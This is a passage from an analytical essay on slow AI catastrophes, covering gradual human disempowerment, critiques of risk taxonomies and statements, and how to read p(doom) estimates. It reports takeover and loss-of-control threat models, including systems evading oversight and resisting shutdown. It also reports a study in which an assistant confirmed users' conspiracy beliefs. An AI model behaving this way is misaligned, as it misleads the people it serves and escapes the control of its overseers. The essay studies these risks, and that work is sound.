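Where a slow AI scenario falls in Bostrom's 2002 classes depends on whether a civilization run by AI counts as posthuman, because shrieks and whimpers both presuppose posthumanity. AI systems fit his description of posthumans in some respects, since they could be far more intelligent than people and need not age. But he meant beings that humans might become, and humans would build a machine economy that pushes them aside rather than develop into it.

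Bostrom did not apply this condition strictly, because he allowed that a sufficiently capable superintelligence might itself be a form of posthumanity. If machines count as posthumanity, a world of disempowered people is a shriek when the machines have narrow goals from the start, and a whimper when they begin well and drift. If machines don't count, the same world is a crunch for as long as human life continues, but none of the four classes fits if people then die out gradually.

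In a mixed case, AI might first give people much longer lives and greater abilities, and only then displace them. These people would clearly be posthuman, so their gradual loss of everything they valued would fully meet Bostrom's 2002 definition of a whimper.

| Scenario | If machines count as posthuman (2002) | If they do not (2002) | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's "whimper" | Shriek or whimper | Crunch, unless people are enhanced | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia |
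| Christiano's "bang", with human survivors | Shriek | Crunch | Flawed realization, if technology matures | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Production web | Shriek or whimper | No class | Flawed realization, or extinction if the machines soon fail | Extinction |
| Enfeeblement | Shriek, if most value is lost | Crunch | Depends on how far technology develops and what it is used for | Dystopia, if life has little value |
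| Accumulative collapse, with human survivors | Crunch | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Relative disempowerment | Shriek or whimper, if most value is lost | Crunch, unless people are enhanced | Flawed realization, if most value is lost | Dystopia, if little value remains |
| Absolute disempowerment | Shriek or whimper | Crunch, or no class if people die out | Flawed realization, stagnation or extinction | Dystopia or extinction |

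The later schemes avoid the question about posthumanity but raise new questions about who belongs to "humanity". Unlike Bostrom in 2013, Kasirzadeh deliberately uses the word for humans alone, on the grounds that most writing about AI risk concerns them. On her usage, a flourishing civilization of machines would do nothing to make up for the loss of the human one.

### Warnings, owners and voters

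One objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about disempowerment and help them prevent it. This does not apply to Christiano's scenario, because he assumes that people have failed to build such systems. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

They argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every system did what its user asked. A company's AI could warn the directors that replacing the last human managers would be bad for humanity. But if the directors listened and their competitors didn't, the company would lose business and the replacement would happen anyway, because the directors couldn't prevent it on their own.

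This reply works if AI only gives each user good advice. It is weaker if AI also helps users reach binding agreements with each other, because the lack of agreement causes the trouble. Kulveit and colleagues partly concede this, since their proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests and tools for forecasting, bargaining and cooperation. They also say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether such tools would arrive early enough and whether the most powerful companies and states would use them.

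Critics also point out that people would still own the companies. A fully automated firm can be as efficient as any other and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who can spend them as they like. In Christiano's scenario, investors own the firms but depend on manipulative advisers to tell them what their money achieves. Kulveit and colleagues add that machines may act too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise. They also cite Beren Millidge's essay on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

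The aristocracy is a better example of relative decline than of absolute disempowerment. It shows that owning the old sources of wealth does not secure a share of the new ones, but many of the families stayed rich for generations. Shareholders in AI companies, unlike most of the landowners, would also own the new source of wealth. The danger for them is that the law might stop protecting their property, and that depends on who controls the state.

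Voters might protect it, but Kulveit and colleagues point again to the oil states and warn that AI could let a state predict and prevent unrest. The oil states give this argument some support. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive the loss of a fiscal motive if they are strong when the money arrives. But Norway still needs people to staff its offices and army, and a state with capable enough machines would not.

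### Resistance and regional differences

Petr Jedlička makes the most sustained sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. imagine a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–12 to the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of the same response to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters' demands for protective rules. The people who stand to lose their jobs this time include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

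Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly and protects workers more strongly, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. He therefore thinks AI will spread at several speeds and along several paths. His central idea is a "social singularity", a point at which people react to the expected arrival of very powerful AI strongly enough to change or even prevent it.

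He overstates his case when he says that the feedback in both accounts only ever makes things worse, since both writers include resistance, although they expect it to fail. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she describes a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. In her account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Christiano expects populist campaigns for reform, but he expects most of them to be badly directed.

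Whether it would fail is an open question, and Jedlička's historical cases do not settle it in his favour. He acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Regional differences are the better argument, because a loss that spares a large part of the world is not yet a loss for all of humanity. Christiano and Kulveit et al. argue, however, that countries that hold back will fall behind the rest. This is the same competitive pressure as in the evolutionary argument, and the same remedies would weaken it, such as international agreements or weapons that favour defence.

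### A fast takeover instead

The last major objection is that a sudden takeover by AI would come before any slow process could finish. Christiano largely accepts this as a limit on his account. He assumes that society deploys AI fairly widely before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, which he says is less likely the faster AI improves. If the transition is fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar picture of a system that takes its makers by surprise. He thinks the underlying problems would be much the same but would occur inside one AI laboratory.

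Kulveit and colleagues claim only that disempowerment could happen even if AI never made a sudden jump and never planned to seize power. Their argument does not depend on a slow transition being certain. If a takeover came first, the argument would be irrelevant, but it would still be correct about what would otherwise have happened.

A slow loss of influence could also leave people more vulnerable to a fast one. In Christiano's account, the bang is most dangerous in a world that has already automated its police, armies and bureaucracies, because people can no longer manage without the systems that fail. The two parts of his scenario would then be stages of one catastrophe. A society that kept more of its work in human hands would be harder to take over suddenly or disempower gradually.

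### Models and measurements

Most attempts to model gradual disempowerment are still diagrams. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path in which AI becomes capable, spreads widely and displaces workers, who then cannot afford basic necessities, but it does not estimate how likely each step is. It follows Kasirzadeh in defining gradual loss of control as a weakening that ends with a critical event, yet its example is a disempowerment scenario with no such event. The two kinds of scenario call for different remedies, because protecting power grids would help against the cyberattack Kasirzadeh describes but would not help people who had lost their incomes.

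Jedlička discusses a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself without interruption. Ishizaki and Sugiyama say the model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so it cannot be used to test whether people would intervene.

There is better evidence about how people use AI now. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. Someone who relies on satellite navigation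 and can no longer steer by the stars is no less able to go where they want, so a lost skill is not always a sign of enfeeblement.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In tests, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of human ratings. Agreement within one step is a generous standard on a four-step scale, and it leaves room for error in counting rare severe cases.

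| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted and acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
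| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% |

In severe cases the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged. The rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, especially after May 2025. They do not know why, though different people may have begun to leave feedback. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favourably than average. This somewhat supports the claim that competition could favour disempowering products, since a company that trained its AI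 to please users might unintentionally make the problem worse.

The researchers did not measure permanence, because they looked at single conversations and did not follow anyone over time. They describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they studied. Some of their clearest evidence suggests that the harm was temporary. They detected harm partly through expressions of regret, and a person who regrets sending a message that "wasn't me" has recovered their own judgment. Anyone who had permanently lost their judgment would express no regret, so this method would not count them.

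The link between individual and structural disempowerment is still a hypothesis. Sharma and colleagues suggest that human-AI teams will compete with people working alone before machines compete with everyone. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the users' values less faithfully, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require comparing the work of such teams with that of people working alone, and checking whether the less faithful teams win.

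Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, such as the share of GDP produced by AI, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These could show a decline in human influence, but not whether the decline can be reversed. Evidence of that would have to come from attempts to reverse it, which could show, for example, whether a company or ministry that had automated a department could still run it with people, and how long the change back would take.

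Some familiar indicators may also change too late to serve as a warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. A government that monitored wages would see them rising for most of the period in which it could still act.

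## Checking which slow outcomes an AI risk framework leaves out

Many public statements and research papers about AI define their subject by its worst outcome, and the outcome they choose is often human extinction. Four questions help a reader find out whether such a document covers slow catastrophes as well:

1. Does it cover outcomes other than death or extinction?
2. Does it distinguish permanent losses from those that people could recover from?
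3. Does it cover harm that builds up without an incident, such as an attack or a system's escape?
4. Does it treat stagnation, dystopia and value erosion as separate outcomes?

The answers have to come from each document's definitions, because similar terms can mean different things. For instance, Bostrom's "plateauing" means that civilization stops advancing, while a "plateau" in writing about AI usually means only that AI stops improving.

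### Two public statements

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is the shortest document to check. The American non-profit released it in May 2023, with signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many leading scientists. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

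Extinction is the only effect of AI mentioned in the sentence. It is permanent, and it could be slow, since the wording does not require a sudden event. The sentence does not cover a permanent dictatorship run with AI, or a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

A short preamble mentions a "broad spectrum" of other risks without listing them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of "immediate AI risks" and contrasted them with the danger that future AI could pose to human existence. He therefore treated disempowerment as a present problem rather than a way humanity might permanently lose its potential. He was aware of the second possibility, because the overview of catastrophic risks he co-wrote that year discussed enfeeblement.

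The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is broader. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The concerns listed in its context paragraph start with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", continue with losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and end with national security risks and "even potential human extinction".

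This list includes outcomes other than extinction, and people could become economically obsolete without any incident. It does not separate temporary outcomes from permanent ones, so a country that loses its civil liberties for ten years is grouped with one that loses them forever. The loss of freedom comes close to dystopia, but the list omits stagnation and competition wearing away what people value.

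### An official report and a risk database

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) had room for much more. Its co-authors include Kasirzadeh, who proposed the idea of accumulative risk, and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so some of the team knew the slow scenarios. A summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, describes three groups of risks: malicious use of AI, AI malfunctions, and systemic harm from AI, for example to the labour market.

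The report also covers loss of control, in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report warns that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. The loss could therefore be permanent. The legal blog Inside Privacy's summary says this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Kulveit and colleagues' process of disempowerment, however, requires none of these abilities.

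Gradual harms belong to the systemic group, which includes risks to "human autonomy". Computer Weekly explains these as the risk that relying on AI tools will weaken people's memory and critical thinking and lead them to trust a machine's answers too readily. This is close to enfeeblement, but on the scale of one person. In these summaries, the loss that might be permanent comes from systems that escape control, while people might recover from the gradual losses. Gradual disempowerment is slow but might also be permanent, which makes it easy to miss.

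*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and review of AI risks, starts its classification of causes from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts dangers by timing and cause. An AI system can become dangerous before or after deployment. The danger can come from outside the system, through malice, error or the environment, or from the system itself. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain belongs under "post-deployment" and "on purpose".

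"Timing" in this scheme doesn't measure speed, so a takeover that lasts an afternoon and a decline that lasts fifty years could both be classified as beginning after deployment. The scheme also has no category for the combined effect of many harms. It could classify the fake news, the cyberattack and the job losses in Kasirzadeh's thought experiment individually, but not the collapse they cause together. Counting how often each kind of cause appears in a database therefore reveals little about how well the database covers slow catastrophes.

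### Two academic taxonomies

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cover only scenarios where "all or almost all humans are killed". They divide these into five paths: killing intended by a state, by another institution, by an individual or by an AI system, and killing that no one intended. Critch's production web, in which automated companies destroy what people need to live, would fit the last path, so the taxonomy can include a slow extinction, but it excludes every future in which most people survive, even a very bad one.

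The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use a wider definition. They consider the next few thousand years and distinguish four bad outcomes:

- extinction, in which no humans are left;
- near-extinction, in which the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer "make meaningful choices and control their own destiny";
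- loss of control, in which AI systems rule but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

Cappelen and colleagues count the first three as existential risks, but not loss of control alone. It is unclear how they would classify relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. These people have kept their autonomy if "their own destiny" means each person's life, but have lost it if the phrase means the future of humanity.

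| Document | Outcomes besides death or extinction | Permanent loss | Harm without an incident | Stagnation, dystopia and value erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | None | Extinction only | Possible under the wording | None of the three |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Disempowerment; loss of freedom, dignity and control | Explicit only for extinction | Yes, economic obsolescence | Elements of dystopia |
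| International AI Safety Report | Loss of control; harm to jobs and autonomy | Loss of control may be irreversible | Yes, growing reliance on AI | Not among its three groups of risks |
| Critch and Tsimerman | None | Death of all or almost all humans | Possible under "unintended" | Excluded by definition |
| AI Survival Stories | Loss of autonomy | Considers thousands of years | Yes, according to the reply to critics | Counts an AI plateau as survival |

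None of the five separates stagnation, dystopia and value erosion. The first two questions are easier to satisfy, but different parts of a document usually satisfy them, as in the safety report.

### The survival stories and their critics

Cappelen and colleagues start from a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. AI may never become extremely powerful, because the science proves too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, humanity may survive because the AI's goals keep it from destroying us (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

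These four stories are layers in a Swiss cheese model: each can fail, but any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes two main objections. One is that the definition of existential risk leaves out wellbeing. AI systems might compete with people for resources until the average human life was so bad that the situation was on a par with extinction. She thinks Cappelen and colleagues could easily add this outcome to their model.

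Her objection about accumulative risk is harder to accommodate. In the model, one working layer is enough to protect humanity, which makes sense if the threat is a single overwhelming system. But if many weaker systems gradually make society fragile, a technical plateau does not remove the threat, because those systems are still there in banks, ministries and armies. Suppose that in the example above, a technical plateau leaves a 10% chance that society collapses in this way. Since the plateau has a 50% chance of happening, this adds five percentage points to the total risk, which rises from 6.25% to 11.25%.

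Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would give enough warning. Cappelen and colleagues had suggested that a serious AI accident might persuade the world to adopt a ban, but she argues that a system losing its resilience may absorb every shock until it is close to failure. She gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures never led to stricter rules. By the time a failure was large enough to alarm anyone, the whole system was in danger.

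Cappelen and colleagues reply that the two objections are independent. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors at bare subsistence, and a slow accumulation of power could end in extinction. They also say that their model already covers accumulative risk because it looks so far ahead. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity extinct over several centuries, this would not count as a technical plateau, since the systems would have proved powerful enough to cause extinction.

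This reply preserves the model's logic, but it changes "technical plateau" to mean that AI never becomes capable of causing an existential catastrophe by any route, including slow ones, rather than that AI research has stalled. If language models stopped improving, that would then be only weak evidence for a technical plateau, because the models already in use might be enough to cause a slow catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the reply should therefore lower the probability they assign to the first layer.

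Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition omitted permanently low welfare, but doubt that including it would change the result much. They sketch three possible futures: humans and AI coexist peacefully, humans control AI, or AI controls humans. They struggle to see how the first two could produce lasting misery, although humans might impoverish themselves by spending vast resources on keeping AI under control. For the third to produce it, the AI systems would have to want people to live badly. They question why AI that pushed people down to subsistence while competing for resources would stop there rather than drive them to extinction.

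This argument has two gaps. First, some humans could use AI to control the rest, as in the scenarios of an ageless dictator with a loyal machine army. Humans would then control AI, but most people might be miserable for as long as the regime lasted. Second, competition can hold a population at subsistence without anyone wanting it to, as the spread of early farming suggests.

Another critic, the philosopher Leonard Dung, pointed out that the paper might have missed some survival stories, so its method gives only an upper bound on the risk. His example was a world with many superintelligent systems, where aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle and offer a simple model of such a world, in which humanity's share of all resources roughly matches the share of systems that are aligned, provided the systems bargain instead of fighting.

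If that share is small, humanity survives but may still lose enough of its potential to count as an existential catastrophe, as in Christiano's whimper. The upper bound that Dung describes therefore applies only to the outcomes Cappelen and colleagues count, and the risk of losing most of humanity's potential could exceed it.

### Agreement on extinction

Slow outcomes may be missing from the Center for AI Safety's statement because people with different fears can agree most easily that extinction would be bad. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the signatories kept to twenty-two words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a menu of thirty possible interventions "dilutes the message", which is a reason to keep the statement short but does not explain why extinction is the only outcome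 in it.

Not everyone who signed the statement agreed about extinction, either. Within days of its release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had signed because he put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Kasirzadeh also signed, and later argued that writing about existential risk neglects slow paths. Signing a sentence about extinction is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks extinction is likely or that other outcomes matter less.

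Later statements suggest that listing more harms need not discourage people from signing. The Statement on Superintelligence, dated 22 October 2025 in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), has more than 71,000 signatures. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Over 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a statement about AI's economic and social effects, according to a passage from *The New Republic* in TagTeam's *We Must Act Now*. The superintelligence statement had five laureates among its signatories when the newsletter appeared.

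These comparisons are rough, because the statements came out at different times and different people were asked to sign them. They still count against the idea that extinction is the only common ground. Agreement on the superintelligence statement may have been easy because its demand doesn't refer to any outcome, so a person who expects mass unemployment and one who expects extinction can both support a ban without settling who is right.

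### Measurable triggers

A law or company policy that restricts AI once it becomes too dangerous needs a way to tell when that has happened. It is easier to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen than whether a society is losing its ability to change course. This could explain why such a policy omits slow outcomes, but not why the Statement on AI Risk does, since the Statement sets no threshold.

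Vredenburgh shows that more data alone would not resolve the difficulty, because decision-makers must also choose whether to apply the precautionary principle to each decision or to a whole series. The principle tells them, roughly, to avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a government forbids any step that adds one percentage point or more to the risk of catastrophe, and each year of AI development adds 0.2 points. Judged one year at a time, development never breaks the rule, but after fifty years the accumulated risk is about 9.5%.

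Cappelen and colleagues think the principle would work if people applied it properly. Each year's development embeds AI more deeply and makes it harder to remove, which makes development the next year more likely. A careful government would include that effect when it judged this year's risk. It could also limit the total risk, and in the example a limit of 5% would stop development in the twenty-sixth year. They concede that it may be hard to tell when the risk has reached the limit, and nobody can measure an annual increase of 0.2 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe.

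Bank regulation suggests that indirect measures might be enough. Since the financial crisis, central banks have relied more on stress tests, which estimate whether banks could still meet their capital and liquidity requirements after a sudden shock. Regulators can set a threshold for fragility and act before a bank fails. An equivalent for AI might test whether a ministry could keep paying pensions if its automated systems went down for a month. Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop such measures.

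Slow harms can also lead to laws without an accident or measurement to trigger them. New Jersey forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, and Cappelen and colleagues trace this to old worries about automation in the industry. They mention it as an exception, since unrest over automation has usually led only to temporary delays. The need for triggers therefore explains well why slow outcomes are hard to regulate, but it explains less well why documents that regulate nothing leave them out.

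### Slow harms as social policy

Writers also tend to divide AI risks into two subjects. Kasirzadeh describes a long-standing split between existential risks, which are global and irreversible, and ethical or social risks, which are assumed to be limited and recoverable. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to speak about existential risk, said in a 2023 interview that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru.

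Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the split. Discussions of existential risk developed around AI agents that pursue goals in an environment, while work on ethical risks covered many other kinds of system. Several prominent writers on existential risk also hold views, such as longtermism, that some people who study ethical risks find irrelevant or objectionable.

Slow catastrophes do not fit neatly on either side of this division, because they develop at the pace of a social problem but are as permanent as an existential one. Critics of the focus on extinction do not necessarily cover them either. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked why the Statement on AI Risk concentrated on extinction. They wanted more attention to urgent problems, such as the war in Ukraine, climate change and the harm AI was already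 doing. A loss of human influence that took a century would not be urgent in that sense either.

Public debate has kept the same division. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) distinguishes Americans' newer alarm about extinction from their older irritation over jobs, power bills and data centres.

Of the three explanations, this one fits the most documents. It accounts for Hendrycks's list of immediate risks and for the systemic group in the safety report, without assuming that anyone left out slow outcomes deliberately. In practice, a labour ministry that treats automation as a jobs problem will check whether displaced workers find new work or receive enough support, but it has no reason to check whether people could still take back control of the economy if they wanted to.

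### Whether faster progress made stagnation irrelevant

Stagnation is the hardest of the older classes to find in writing about AI. A likely reason is that people expect AI to speed up research, so a permanent halt no longer seems likely. MacAskill's priorities changed in this way between 2022 and 2025. Cappelen and colleagues likewise argue that a technical plateau is doubtful, because AI systems that improve AI would speed up further improvement.

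A simpler explanation is that most causes of stagnation on Bostrom's lists, such as the exhaustion of resources, have nothing to do with AI, so a document about risks from AI can reasonably leave them out. In such documents, a plateau in AI progress is a neutral forecast or even good news. The Australian summary of the safety report lists the prospect that AI "could slow or plateau" by 2030 as one of several possibilities, and Cappelen and colleagues describe a plateau as one of the ways humanity survives.

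Neither explanation is a reason to drop the class, because AI could also cause stagnation, for instance through the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario if nobody rebuilt. Attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe could have the same result. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that would protect people for thousands of years, and they consider three versions: forbidding systems more powerful than today's, banning machine learning entirely, or banning artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. A world without computers could hardly reach technological maturity. A few thousand years is only a short delay by Bostrom's standards, but if nobody ever lifted the ban, his scheme would class it as an existential catastrophe, even though Cappelen and colleagues would count it as survival.

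The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids this problem by including conditions for ending its ban, but those conditions help only if people can meet them. Scientists might never agree that superintelligence was safe, and the public might never want it.

### When a narrow definition is right

A document can be useful without covering every slow catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy to answer people in policy debates who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask how. Because they consider only ways this could happen, they can divide all the possibilities into five paths and say that human survival requires blocking every one. Dividing up "futures that waste most of humanity's potential" as neatly would require first settling what makes a future valuable.

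A narrow definition also makes disagreements clearer. People who disagree about the probability of extinction mean the same thing by it, but two people who disagree about the probability of dystopia may differ only about which societies count as dystopias. Cappelen and colleagues note that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability, and they invite readers to substitute their own terms. That is reasonable as long as readers also adjust the probabilities.

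The Center for AI Safety also had a narrow purpose, which was to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show experts how many others took them seriously. One sentence about extinction did this better than a page of definitions could have. But it also led newspapers to report that experts feared extinction. Schneier had not meant to say that, and he regretted signing.

Narrowing becomes dangerous when people use such a document to choose between policies, because a measure that reduces extinction risk may increase another risk. Lazar and colleagues complained that AI industry leaders had proposed regulations that would further cement their own power. Suppose strict licensing lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 3%, but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 6% by concentrating control of the most powerful AI. The total chance of an existential catastrophe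 would rise from 6% to 9%, yet the policy would be a clear success if judged by extinction alone.

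## Reading probability estimates for slow catastrophes

Weighing a licensing policy in this way requires separate probabilities for extinction and for permanent dictatorship, and hardly anyone publishes both. Most estimates cover extinction alone or combine it with other outcomes. People who work on AI often call their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe "p(doom)". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Before using such a figure, a reader needs to know which outcomes it covers, over what period, and whose opinion it is.

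### Bostrom's judgments

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion. The estimate covers all four of his classes of disaster and has no end date. In 2013 he described estimates of 10–20% for this century as "fairly typical" among people who had examined the issue. The two statements are compatible, because the risk with no time limit must be at least as large as the risk for one century.

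Bostrom compared his classes only loosely and did not divide the 25% among them. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and gave the shriek scenarios "substantial probability". He gave the two whimpers, evolutionary erosion and alien conquest, "significant probability", but considered only erosion a weighty concern for long-term strategy. These remarks would fit a split of 15% for bangs, 1% for crunches, 6% for shrieks and 3% for whimpers, but also one of 8%, 1%, 8% and 8%. Neither split would give the probability of a slow catastrophe, since crunches and shrieks can happen quickly or slowly.

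His total also relies partly on indirect arguments, which do not examine particular disasters. One starts from the absence of visible aliens. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable, and humanity may not have taken it yet. If this argument were strong, it would support some classes of catastrophe more than others, because a static world government that never left Earth would help explain the absence of visible aliens, but a flawed machine civilization that spread across the galaxy would not. Bostrom concluded that we could not yet infer much from the argument about humanity's chances either way.

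He also suspected that films and novels make people overestimate scenarios that would make a good story, and suggested giving more credence to boring ones. This might be a reason to raise one's estimate for a long plateau, but hardly for dystopia, which has been the subject of successful novels.

### Extinction, all catastrophes and lasting tyranny

Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for the probability of human extinction before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). Sandberg and Bostrom listed eight causes of death, including wars, pandemics and superintelligent AI, and participants estimated the probability that each would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. These estimates would not cover a dystopia in which nobody died early. Several participants added totalitarian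 world government or resource crunches to the list, but the report gives no probabilities for them. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results with "a grain of salt", partly because they had omitted blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

Ord's estimate of one in six covers existential catastrophes of every kind, including unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, over the next hundred years. For the whole future, he gave humanity about an even chance of avoiding every such catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential, which makes the risk of failure about three times his figure for the century. Quoting either number without its period could make Ord sound far more or far less worried than he is.

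Caplan estimated a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He expects world government to be the main route to lasting tyranny, and his estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Spread evenly over ten centuries, 5% is about half a percentage point per century. The figure leaves out dystopias without a totalitarian government and includes regimes that might fall after a thousand years, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of unrecoverable dystopia.

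Converting probabilities from one period to another is easy to get wrong. Leslie estimated a 30% risk of extinction over five centuries, which an archived encyclopedia article, *Global catastrophic risk*, gives as around 9% per century. The correct figure is about 7% per century, since a constant risk of 9% per century would reach 38% after five centuries.

### Why subtraction fails

Subtracting one source's estimate of extinction risk from another's estimate for all existential catastrophes does not give the probability of dystopia. Subtracting the Oxford poll's 19% for extinction from Ord's one in six, or 16.7%, for all existential catastrophes gives an impossible −2.3%, because the estimates come from people who disagreed and were considering slightly different centuries. Using Bostrom's 25% instead of Ord's figure gives 6%, which looks reasonable but is no more meaningful.

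Asking the same people both questions would not be enough if the survey reported only medians. Suppose that three people answer as follows:

| Respondent | Extinction | Other existential catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Ben | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Clara | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Mean | 10% | 13.3% | 23.3% |

Subtracting the median for extinction from the median total gives 1%, although the median answer for the other catastrophes is 9%. Subtracting the means gives the correct mean, 13.3%, but here most of that comes from Clara's answer.

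Even a correct remainder includes collapse and stagnation as well as dystopia, so it is not the probability of dystopia alone. It also leaves out some slow catastrophes, because if falling birth rates or a production web gradually ended the human race, that would be counted in the extinction column.

Dates can also distort the remainder. Suppose people permanently lose control of society in 2080 and die out in 2200. This counts as a catastrophe by 2100 if the question includes disempowerment, but not if it covers only extinction. Subtracting the extinction estimate from the broader one would therefore count it as a catastrophe that people survive.

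### Surveys that merge the outcomes

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One respondent might put extinction at 10% and disempowerment without extinction at almost zero, and another might believe the reverse. Both would answer 10%, so readers couldn't tell which outcome each respondent thought more likely.

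*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for both the general version, which had no time limit, and a version limited to the next hundred years. It was 10% for a version that covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

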